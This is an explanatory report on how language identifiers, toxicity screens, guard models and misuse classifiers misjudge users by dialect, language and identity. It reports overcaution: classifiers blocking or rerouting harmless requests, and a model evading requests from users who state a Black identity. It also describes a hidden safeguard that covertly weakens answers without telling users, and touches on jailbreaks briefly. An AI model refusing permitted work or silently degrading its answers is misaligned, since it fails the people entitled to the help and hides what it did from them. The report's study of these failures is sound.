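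A tool's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test includes languages it doesn't support. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers on five collections of text. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a language's texts that a tool identifies with the share of the tool's labels for that language that are correct. LangDetect averaged 41.9 out of 100 over all the languages and 91.3 over only those it supports. GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, scored 77.8 and 89.4.

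Language identifiers can also omit widely spoken languages. *AfroLID* (Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues, 2022) introduced an identifier for 517 African languages and varieties and compared it with five older tools. Three of those tools, including langid.py, did not cover Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba, which each have tens of millions of speakers. A fourth, CLD3, covered Yoruba but scored 25 on it, while AfroLID scored 98.

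AfroLID did worse than CLD3 on Zulu, however, scoring 50 against 89. This may be because its longer list of languages includes more close relatives that it can confuse with Zulu.

Creoles are especially easy to mislabel, because they grew out of contact between languages and often share most of their words with a larger one. The older tool Franc covers several African creoles, but its results vary enormously:

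| Language | Franc | AfroLID |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 78 | 98 |
| Seychellois Creole | 82 | 94 |
| Sango | 18 | 94 |
| Cape Verdean Creole | 4 | 98 |

AfroLID's scores probably overstate its accuracy, since its test sentences came from the same collections as its training sentences. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) made a harder test in *CommonLID* by asking volunteers, mostly language researchers, to label lines from real web pages in 109 languages. They concluded that existing tests overstate accuracy on web text for many languages. One likely reason is that much of the available training text for small languages is religious, and its style differs from that of most messages to a helpline.

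The CommonLID team used langid.py to remove stray English lines from their data, but had to switch it off for Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because it removed too many genuine lines. Their test may still be too easy because they found candidate pages with existing identifiers, and text that those tools fail to recognise rarely reached a volunteer.

Informal writing also lowers scores. In Ojo and colleagues' tests, GlotLID scored 93.3 on professionally translated sentences and 71.8 on tweets, though style may not account for the whole drop because the two collections cover different languages. The best tool on the tweets was langid.py, which scored 77.4 there but only 30.0 on the translated sentences. The tweets were in just eight languages, most of which langid.py supports, while the translations were in about 200. An operator who knows which languages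 its users write in should therefore test identifiers on those users' messages rather than choose the one with the best average score.

### Mixed languages and borrowed alphabets

Many people use two languages in one sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Ojo and colleagues collected such sentences and checked whether each tool's two highest-ranked labels were the two languages present. The best result was 16%, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish. No tool identified both languages in even 1% of the English-Hindi sentences. The tools were usually much better at identifying one of the two languages, often English. Developers train these tools to choose one language, which does little to make the sentence's other language rank second.

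The students in Bush and colleagues' study rarely mixed languages within a message (1.6% to 3.2% of messages), but they often changed language between messages. Depending on the topic and the model, 28% to 67% of them switched at least once in a five-minute conversation. Most spoke three or four of Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba), which langid.py doesn't cover. The researchers warn against systems that detect the language once and keep it for the whole session. Such a system could mislabel the messages a student sends after switching.

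The alphabet is normally a strong clue to the language. AfroLID scored 100 on Vai and on Coptic, each of which has a script that no other language on its list uses. This clue is lost when people type their language in Latin letters, as many Hindi and Arabic speakers do on their phones. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous version of the identifier covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs often write in Latin letters too. In a large web collection that relied on that version, about half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian.

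For romanized text, even a correct language label can lead to the wrong model. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) tested an English model and a multilingual one on customer messages that each belonged to one of three departments. When the messages were in Arabic script, the English model chose the right department 32% of the time, about as often as guessing, and the multilingual model 89%. When they mixed English with Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters and digits), the English model was right 88% of the time and the multilingual model 73%. A router that correctly labelled these mixed messages as Arabic would have sent them to the multilingual model, which was the weaker of the two on this text.

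That is only weak evidence, because there were 51 Arabizi messages and a language model wrote them all. The multilingual model still scored slightly higher on Hindi in Latin letters, 79% to 74%. Across all the mixed and romanized messages, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

### Discarding text by language

Builders of training datasets discard enormous amounts of text by language, with good reason. Dent and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which a rare language has 10,000 documents among 100 billion on the web. A tool that finds 99% of them and wrongly labels 0.01% of everything else as that language returns 9,900 correct documents and 10 million wrong ones. Dataset builders therefore care most about precision, the share of texts with a given label that belong to that language.

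Fedorova and colleagues gave OpenLID-v3 a separate label for text that is not in a human language, such as computer code. They also recommend leaving a text unlabelled if its most likely language has a probability below 0.5. Without these options, the tool has to assign every text to one of its languages, and some labels become what the researchers call trash bins. Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy, became one in the previous version, which applied the label to text in Francoprovençal, for instance, a language missing from its list.

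Coverage fell most when the researchers combined OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID and accepted a label only if both tools agreed. They tested this on Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian.

| | Precision | Share of each language's texts found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v3 alone | 96.5% | 74.2% |
| GlotLID alone | 97.6% | 75.2% |
| Both must agree | 98.5% | 69.0% |

The loss varied widely by language, which the averages do not show. Requiring the two tools to agree removed 45% of the Venetian texts but hardly any of the Ligurian and Friulian ones. On a set of Twitter users who wrote in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the tools never agreed, so the combination accepted nothing.

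The "not a language" label is also applied to real speech. Among speeches from Balkan parliaments, it was most often applied to those with long, ungrammatical sentences and colloquial wording.

A dataset builder can accept losing half of the Venetian text on the web if the remaining text is clean. A helpline with the same settings would discard people's questions to avoid little more than a few wasted replies.

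### Translating and routing

Other services keep the text but use the language label to choose how to process it. Dent and colleagues typed a sentence into Google Translate in Louisiana Creole, which a few thousand people speak. The sentence meant "I just made this example to show why it does not work". Google Translate identified it as Bambara, a language of Mali, and translated it as "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa". If a translator like this processed input before it reached a core model, the model would receive the garbled English instead of the user's sentence.

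The bad translation was to be expected, because Google Translate doesn't support Louisiana Creole, but the user also couldn't correct the label. The menu offered French and Haitian Creole but not Louisiana Creole. Dent and colleagues describe the same problem on social media, where automatic translation often mislabels Louisiana Creole as French and causes misunderstandings in groups trying to revive the language.

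They suggest a commercial reason why companies don't add more labels. Once a platform recognises a language, its speakers may expect moderation, abuse detection and other support in it, which costs money and brings in little revenue. A company could still recognise a language and tell the user that it isn't supported, which would at least make the error visible.

Routing errors can be harmless. The models in PolyRoute come with a router that is supposed to send English messages to the English model and all others to the multilingual one. Khan and Kumar K S gave it 322 messages in 12 other languages, and it sent 313 to the multilingual model. The nine it misrouted were all among the 28 Turkish messages, and both models chose the right department for all nine.

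Nine messages are too few to show that misrouting Turkish is safe. Even if the English model failed on a quarter of such messages, it would still have about an 8% chance of getting all nine right. The nine also seem to have been easy. On the other 19 Turkish messages, the English model got about 10 right and the multilingual model 12. Some of the nine may not have been misrouted, since a check by the researchers flagged two messages in the Turkish set as English.

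A perfect router would not have improved the result. The routed system chose the right department for 77.3% of the messages, the same score the multilingual model got when it received all of them. Training that model on examples of the task raised its score to 96.6%. The weak point was therefore the model behind the router, which an operator who looked only at routing accuracy would have missed.

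### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to let the identifier abstain when its confidence falls below a cut-off. This helps only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, and a cut-off of 0.5 or even 0.99 would not have caught the tweets that langid.py labelled as Danish. How the service handles unlabelled text matters more than the exact cut-off. Discarding the text still excludes people, whereas asking the user to pick a language, or passing the text to a model that handles many, delays the user by a few seconds at most.

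Some texts fit more than one label. Fedorova and colleagues had a Norwegian speaker check a set of texts labelled Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 40% were also valid in the other form, Bokmål. The CommonLID volunteers often disagreed over whether a line was standard Arabic or a dialect, and the team kept both labels when it couldn't settle on one. A service could also keep every plausible label and accept a message if it supports any of them. This works well for closely related languages, but it will help less with code-switching until identifiers get better at detecting the second language.

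Context can help a great deal because it corrects the prior. In an example from Dent and colleagues, a tool assumes that 40% of all text is English and one text in a million is in some rare language. If a message's letters are 100 times as likely in the rare language, English is still the more probable language by 4,000 to one, because its prior is 400,000 times as large. But if the message was posted in a group where half the posts are in each language, the priors are equal, and the same letters favor the rare language by 100 to one.

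Useful context includes a person's app language, earlier messages and stated language preference. Older identifiers such as CLD2 accepted hints like these, but many newer ones can't easily use them. Context raises privacy concerns, as Dent and colleagues acknowledge, and it can mislead a service that trusts it too much. For example, a woman who set her phone to English may still ask about her health in Yoruba. It is safer to let context make each language more or less likely without ruling any out, and to reassess the language with each message.

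Blodgett and colleagues used a demographic model to correct langid.py's errors on American tweets. When langid.py labelled a tweet non-English, they relabelled it as English if at least 90% of its wording fitted what the model had learned from Black, white and Hispanic neighbourhoods. This raised the share of African-American-aligned tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%, and the share of white-aligned tweets from 96.8% to 99.9%.

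The gap nearly disappeared on test tweets that the same model had selected for their strongly aligned wording, so the model was almost bound to accept them as English. Better evidence comes from all 2.2 million test tweets, where the share labelled English rose from 88.0% to 93.4%, and every clear case in a hand-checked sample was English.

The last option is to skip language identification and send the text straight to the core model. Large language models are too slow and expensive for sorting billions of web pages, but a service that will send each message to one anyway saves little by labelling it first. In PolyRoute, a general language model that received every message without routing by language chose the right department 97.2% of the time. It cost more to run than the small models. Other language models had also written the messages and the answers, so real customers would probably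 be harder to serve.

Language identification errors can still occur without a separate classifier. Bush and colleagues told their chatbots to detect the language of each message and reply in it. When one student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, the chatbot answered in Spanish. The student replied, in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Such mismatches accounted for a small share of the language switches in the study, and this one was easy to notice and correct.

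Some services need a language label. A voice service like FarmerChat has to choose a speech recognizer before it has any text, and a service that relies on separate translators has to choose a translator. Users usually know their language, so the service can ask them and let them change it later. The case for a language filter is weak when users type questions to a multilingual model.

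## Toxicity screens

A toxicity screen is a classifier that scores text for abuse, so that an operator can block or hold anything above a threshold. Most of the evidence on these screens comes from comment sections and social media, where companies first used them, but some of the same products now check what people send to language models. *New for Amazon Comprehend*, a post from AWS, suggests using Amazon's toxicity detector this way. OpenAI's moderation service filters hate speech for ChatGPT, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues note in *Lost in Moderation* (2025).

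### From labelled comments to a score

Developers start by having people label a large set of comments as toxic or harmless. One common definition of "toxic" is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make somebody leave the discussion. Hate speech is narrower, since it targets people for belonging to a group. Services define their categories differently, and some hardly define them at all, so two scores with similar names may measure different things.

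Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The free classifier toxic-bert, for example, gives each text six separate scores between 0 and 1, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. A high score means that the text resembles comments that annotators labelled toxic. If the annotators were wrong about some kind of comment, a classifier that accurately reproduces their labels will repeat the mistake. The operator then chooses a threshold.

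### Where the bias comes in

Annotators can misread dialects they don't speak. They may take a joke between friends in African-American English for an insult, and the classifier will learn from that label. In 2019 Sap and colleagues examined several large hate speech datasets and found that features of African-American English were strongly associated with toxic labels in all of them. Models trained on these datasets learned to link the dialect with abuse, even in harmless text.

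A classifier can learn to treat identity words as signs of toxicity even when every label in its training data is correct. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues found that classifiers flagged text that merely mentioned certain groups. People who write abuse often name the group they are attacking, so a dataset built to contain plenty of abuse may have few ordinary sentences with the same words. Hartmann and colleagues looked for neutral words for minorities in HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, and found that annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing them as hate speech.

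Suppose half the comments in a training set are abusive, and "gay" appears in 100 comments, 85 of them abusive. A simple classifier that used only this word would give "I am gay" a score of 0.85. If only 15% of comments containing "happy" are abusive, adding that word multiplies the odds of 85 to 15 by 15 to 85, so "I am gay and happy" scores 0.5. A screen with a threshold of 0.7 would block the first sentence and allow the second, though neither is abusive. Modern classifiers process the whole sentence, but skewed training examples still affect them.

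The third source of error is missing context. A woman who asks an assistant how to report a man for calling her a slur may have to repeat the slur. Some groups also use old insults for themselves with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming. Even a careful human reader can't always distinguish these uses from an attack without knowing who is writing and to whom.

### An audit of five commercial services

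Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. One was Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, which is owned by Google's parent company. The table gives their results on two of the four datasets they used. Civil Comments contains real comments averaging 48 words. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written and contains implicit hate, which insults a group without slurs or threats.

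| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
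| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI's service is doubtful. The researchers report 70.3% accuracy on the same test, and half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, which implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Measured error rates depend as much on the test as on the service. Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Perspective flagged 42.3% of them, compared with 3.3% of the harmless posts in Civil Comments. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage on that test. An operator can't assume that a rate measured on news comments will hold for short questions to an assistant.

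The screens flagged harmless texts about some groups far more often than the averages suggest. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

These rates can't show whether identity words caused the errors, because texts about one group may simply be harder to judge than texts about another. To check, the researchers compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the identity word, using 34 pairs of words. Most words for minorities raised the score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24. With that increase, a harmless sentence that scored 0.4 with the majority word would score 0.64 and fail at a threshold of 0.5.

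Words for women and Black people raised scores only slightly, and words for Latino people mostly lowered them compared with "white". OpenAI's service appeared the least biased in this test.

Two of the researchers read 928 of the false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen to find out what caused them. Neutral sentences that contained an identity word made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of each service's false positives. Counter-speech, in which somebody argues against hate, accounted for 6% to 9%, dialect for 1% to 7%, and reclaimed words for 0% to 10%. The readers judged that 2% to 13% of the supposedly harmless texts were hateful and were unsure about another 9% to 17%, so the actual false positive rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

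All of this measures bias against the people a text mentions, who may not be the people who wrote it. They are often the same people when users ask an assistant about their own lives. Someone who asks "Can my landlord evict me because I'm a lesbian?" would get a less useful answer if she left out the identity word.

### Even treatment and accurate treatment

A second audit seems to contradict the first. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested the OpenAI, Google and Perspective services and one from Clarifai on comments that each mentioned one identity. They compared how often each service flagged comments about different groups. A service that flags 30% of comments about gay people and 20% of those about straight people has a gap of 0.1.

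OpenAI's service had the largest gaps and Google's had almost none. All four services performed least evenly on sexual orientation, which fits the result for "gay" in the word-swapping test.

Google's good result is less impressive than it looks, because Achara and Chhabra's baseline, which labelled comments at random, also treated groups very evenly. Google's service also called a larger share of comments unsafe than the others did. A service that flags most of what it receives has little room to treat groups differently, but it still fails the people it wrongly flags.

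OpenAI's bad result is also hard to interpret. If more of the dataset's comments about gay people were abusive, an accurate classifier would flag more of them. Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this by also comparing comments that were similarly positive or negative about the group. The word-swapping test is better evidence on identity words because it changes only those words, but its sentences were mostly short and artificial. Both results can be right, since OpenAI's service could react only slightly to identity words and still flag real comments about different groups unevenly.

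Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed the gap in some services and widened it in others, so operators can't count on a lenient threshold to close it.

### Which services still operate

The audits describe the services as they were in 2024 or earlier, and companies are now closing two of the five that Hartmann and colleagues tested.

| Service | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Perspective | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
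| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | Closes on 15 March 2027; Microsoft offers a successor |
| Amazon Comprehend toxicity detection | Still available |
| Google text moderation | Still available |
| OpenAI moderation | Still available, though OpenAI may have changed the model |

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing Perspective, and offers users no help with switching to another tool. This affects many websites, since Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021.

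Microsoft is replacing its old service with Azure AI Content Safety. According to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old classifiers supported only English and gave yes-or-no answers, while the new service covers many languages and grades severity. Operators can use these grades to block only severe cases, but a harmless sentence will still be blocked if an identity word causes it to be graded as severe.

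Amazon has made a smaller change, closing a separate feature for classifying unsafe prompts to new customers and pointing them to another product, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. AWS's *DetectToxicContent* still documents the toxicity detector, and Google Cloud's *Moderate text* still explains how to use Google's service. Google's service may return scores for languages it doesn't officially support, on what Google Cloud's *Method* calls a "best effort basis". A field in the response shows whether the language is supported, so an operator can at least avoid blocking anyone because of such a score.

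### How a threshold turns a score into a refusal

Free classifiers can stay in use longer than commercial ones because anyone can keep a copy. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one such classifier, toxic-bert, on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. Half had wording strongly associated with African-American English, and half had wording associated with white speakers, which Ghimire treats as standard American English.

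| Average score | African-American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

The average identity-hate score was almost nine times as high for the African-American English tweets, though both averages were low. The median toxicity score for these tweets was only about 0.05, so most would pass at any ordinary threshold. The harm falls on the minority of tweets with high scores, and that minority is larger in African-American English. Ghimire found that toxic-bert flagged more of the African-American English tweets at every threshold except the most extreme.

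Ghimire argues that the threshold does more harm than the score. A biased score blocks nobody until an operator acts on it, just as Cloudflare's faulty bot scores in 2025 affected only the websites whose rules used them. In the paper's example, "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim scores 0.90. An operator who blocks anything scoring above 0.7 applies the same rule to everyone but blocks only the sentence about the Muslim.

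An operator could remove the difference for this pair with a threshold of 0.6, which would block both sentences, or 0.95, which would pass both. No single threshold removes it for thousands of tweets whose scores are spread across the whole range. Ghimire's conclusion that there is no fair threshold is right for this classifier but may not hold for others, because a better one could give the two dialects much more similar scores.

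The test has other limits. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless without reading them, and a statistical model had assigned the dialects. The difference in obscenity scores suggests that swearing explains part of the gap. Swearing isn't necessarily abuse, but an operator who wants to block swearing would not count all of those cases as errors. The developers of toxic-bert now recommend a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

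### Guard models and local language

Many newer systems screen requests with a guard model, which is usually itself a language model. Guard models can follow a written policy and use more context than older classifiers, but they still learn from examples, most of which are in English.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested several guards on 665 prompts from Taiwan, 133 of which human annotators considered unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe prompts and missed 43.6% of the unsafe ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7.0% of the safe prompts, the highest rate of the guards tested.

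Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labels prompts as safe, controversial or unsafe, and lets the operator decide how to treat the controversial ones. When the researchers used a strict setting that counted controversial prompts as unsafe, the guard flagged 3.9% of safe prompts, about three times as many as when they let controversial prompts through. Eighteen of its 21 errors under the strict setting involved politics. One was on a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, written as if by Taiwan's president.

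A classifier that supports a language may not work well everywhere people speak it. Qwen3Guard was trained on roughly 100,000 Mandarin prompts, but political questions that are sensitive in some Mandarin-speaking places are ordinary conversation in Taiwan. Some words also differ in meaning, such as a Mandarin term that means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere.

The language of a request can also affect guards that check each step an AI agent takes. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that some mid-sized guards blocked up to five percentage points more harmless steps when the request was not in English.

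Evidence on English dialects is less direct. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 disinformation detectors on standard American texts that software had rewritten in 50 English dialects. The software applied grammatical rules, changing "will join forces" to "finna join forces", for example. For detectors trained on the task, scores fell by 1.4% to 3.6% on human-written text and stayed about the same on AI-written text. Some detectors' scores fell by more than 33% on a mixture of human-written and AI-written text.

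These are F1 scores, which combine false positives and false negatives, so the fall doesn't show how many true statements the detectors wrongly flagged. Grammar rules also leave out most of the slang and spelling people use online. The largest drops were for Maltese, Australian and south-eastern English varieties, which suggests unfamiliar grammar can cause errors for speakers who face little prejudice. One multilingual detector averaged 97.2% across pairs of dialects, so detectors can avoid a large drop in performance on dialects, at least on this task.

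### When stating an identity matters more than dialect

Some newer evidence on dialect suggests the opposite. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models for short completions of about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated an identity in standard English, such as being a Black man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African-American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

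Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, stating a Black identity raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one. Stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. Writing in dialect almost eliminated the extra refusals.

Of 1,743 failures to complete a sentence, only 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded more than a quarter of the requests from the user who said he was Black, compared with about 5% of those in African-American English and about 4% of those in standard English with no stated identity. Users who said they were white or Singaporean received another 848 evasions in total, so stating any of these identities seems to have made evasion more likely, especially for the Black user.

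These refusals came from the core model, so the study doesn't show how a separate screen would behave. Each dialect appeared in only one fixed instruction, which the researchers drafted with a language model's help, and the sentence to complete was always in standard English. A person who writes a whole question in dialect could get a different result. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that newer models penalise dialect as toxic-bert does. It also fits the older findings on identity words, since the word "Black" led to more refusals than the dialect did.

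### Is a lower false positive rate a gain?

A low false positive rate alone doesn't make a toxicity screen effective, because a screen that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. On the ToxiGen dataset, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones.

If a forum received 900 harmless comments and 100 hateful ones, and the ToxiGen rates applied, Perspective would block about 11 harmless comments and 25 hateful ones. Amazon's service would block about 65 harmless comments and 48 hateful ones. Perspective would therefore block about 54 fewer harmless comments but let through about 23 more hateful ones.

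The same groups can suffer from both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues found that services flagged harmless text about LGBTQ people too often and also missed much of the implicit hate against them. Google's service flagged a very large share of the harmless ToxiGen texts about disabled people, while most services often missed hate against them. Relying on identity words explains both results, because a classifier that reacts to "gay" may flag harmless text that contains the word and miss an insult that avoids it. Cheerful words such as "lucky" also lowered the scores of some hateful texts.

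A classifier can have a lower false positive rate because it is better or just because its threshold is higher. AUC helps distinguish the two because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 82.9% and Amazon's was 79.2%, although Amazon's service classified more texts correctly (70.4% against 61.6%). Perspective therefore ranked the texts slightly better, and a lower threshold would probably have improved its accuracy on ToxiGen.

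How much a missed text matters depends on who will read it. A hateful comment on a forum reaches the people it insults, while a hateful question to a private assistant reaches a language model, which can decline to help or argue back. The case for accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms is therefore much stronger for a private assistant, unless other people will see the conversation or the user requests something dangerous.

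### Relabelling, context and local policies

Training a classifier on new labels from people who know the local language can reduce both false positives and missed unsafe prompts. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts to make TWGuard. At least two people judged each difficult prompt. The false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%, and the share of unsafe prompts missed fell from 43.6% to 6.0%. A version trained on only 1,078 examples flagged 1.7% of the safe prompts and missed 2.3% of the unsafe ones, so a small organisation could try this.

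The improvement is probably smaller in practice because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Perspective and OpenAI's service had also given most of the safe test prompts low scores already, so the test contained few of the harmless texts that such screens tend to flag. Relabelling can't correct mistakes on texts that the annotators never see, so they should also read a random sample of the low-scoring texts, and the high-scoring ones in dialects that screens are known to misjudge.

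Dialect speakers may be hard to represent in the data. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African-American English in at most 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because quality and toxicity filters had removed it.

A method that takes fewer resources is to copy training sentences and swap their identity words, so that "gay" and "straight" appear equally often with each label. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tried this on a hate speech classifier in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025). After this training, swapping words for Black and white people in a test sentence changed the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.5 percentage points, down from 3.2. But the difference in false positive rates between real comments about the two groups grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

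None of the methods tested improved every measure of fairness. With a small language model as the classifier, an instruction to be fair cut one racial gap from 7.1 to 4.3 points and slightly raised accuracy, but it widened some other gaps, such as the difference in missed hate speech about women and men. An operator using such a method should check false positives and misses for each group, because an improvement on one fairness measure can hide a decline on another.

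More context should help with reclaimed words and reports of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about the sender or the surrounding discussion improved moderation, and recommend further study of such context. An assistant often has useful context already. If the previous message was "my neighbour keeps shouting at me", a slur in the next one is more likely to be a quotation. Adding the user's identity is riskier. It could help a screen recognise a reclaimed word, but it could also trigger the kind of refusals Haq and Saldías found, and it requires people to disclose something they may want to keep private.

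What a screen should block depends on local policy. Chu and colleagues told their annotators to mark a prompt unsafe only if the service should block it before it reached the core model, and to leave sensitive or controversial subjects to that model. This choice probably explains part of TWGuard's advantage, since some of the prompts that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged may have broken a stricter policy. Operators with a flexible tool still need a good policy. They can write their own rules for gpt-oss-safeguard, but in this test it ran with Llama Guard's and blocked more safe prompts than any other guard.

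Some websites are already moving to local rules as Perspective closes. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the forum software company Discourse recommends a language model that each community can adapt to its needs. This suits a group whose members use a reclaimed insult every day, but it suits a minority within the group less well if the majority writes the rules. An operator should therefore ask the people its old screen blocked most often what the new one should let through.

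## Misuse classifiers that block or reroute requests

Misuse classifiers are meant to stop questions whose answers would help somebody make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Toxicity screens can miss these questions because they may be politely worded. False positives mostly affect people in particular jobs or fields of study, such as biologists, clinicians, students, security staff and AI researchers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because the company publicly changed the model's classifiers several times during 2026.

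### Written rules and a safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers are small AI systems that check each request to the much larger core model and each answer as the model produces it. Their training begins with a set of written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, about what to block and what to allow. When Anthropic revised the biology rules in August, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then produced new training examples to match. A harmless use missing from the rules may therefore get few examples and stay blocked.

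According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check files, web search results and stored memory as well as the user's latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A nurse who uploads a 200-page report, for example, could trigger one with an appendix she hasn't read.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks requests from clearly benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. The company wants to block the ambiguous and harmful ones, but it deliberately adds a safety margin by also blocking some requests that are probably benign. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near its boundary, so with a wide margin most of the requests it misses are harmless. The margin also limits jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a prompt to get past a safeguard. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, which may fall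 within the margin.

The burden of blocked or rerouted requests falls on people whose ordinary work resembles dangerous work. A virologist may spend all day asking questions close to those the classifier is meant to catch, whereas a historian will rarely ask one.

### The launch in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 had visible classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival). When one of them flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice of the switch.

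Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company widened them because it had become more worried about well-funded attackers, and because the new model could do more real science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

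The safeguards seem to have worked well against attackers. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers on, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Bug bounty participants did try, and spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

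They also stopped some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist was downgraded on 10 June after asking Fable 5 "What is protein?", but got a normal answer to the same question the next day. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports from users, including one who wanted help editing a résumé for a security architect job. Such reports can't show how common the errors were. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

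Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, and is an average across all users. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5* objects that for people in security work, "that 5% is the job". CovertSwarm is a security firm with an interest in the matter, but a low average is compatible with a very high rate among specialists. If biologists and security staff account for 3% of sessions, and all of those fall back along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate is about 4%, which is still below Anthropic's 5%.

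*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, defends the broad blocking, arguing that without it everybody would have used Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%. This is a good argument. It applies even to the biologist, who already had Opus 4.8 and lost nothing on launch day, though she missed an improvement that her colleagues in other departments got. But the argument justifies the block only until a better classifier is ready.

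The launch also shows how testing the core model can miss problems caused by the classifier in front of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports very low rates of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) on the company's usual safety topics. Those rates describe how the model handles requests that reach it, but on launch day the biology classifier was sending most biology questions elsewhere.

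### The hidden safeguard

The fourth safeguard, the hidden one, weakened answers about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the infrastructure to train one. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction ("steering vectors"), or retrain a small part of the model.

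Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, a separate figure from the 5% of sessions with a visible fallback, and expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, at least 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03/0.1). They probably send much more than average, which would lower the share, but the loss could still have been serious for them.

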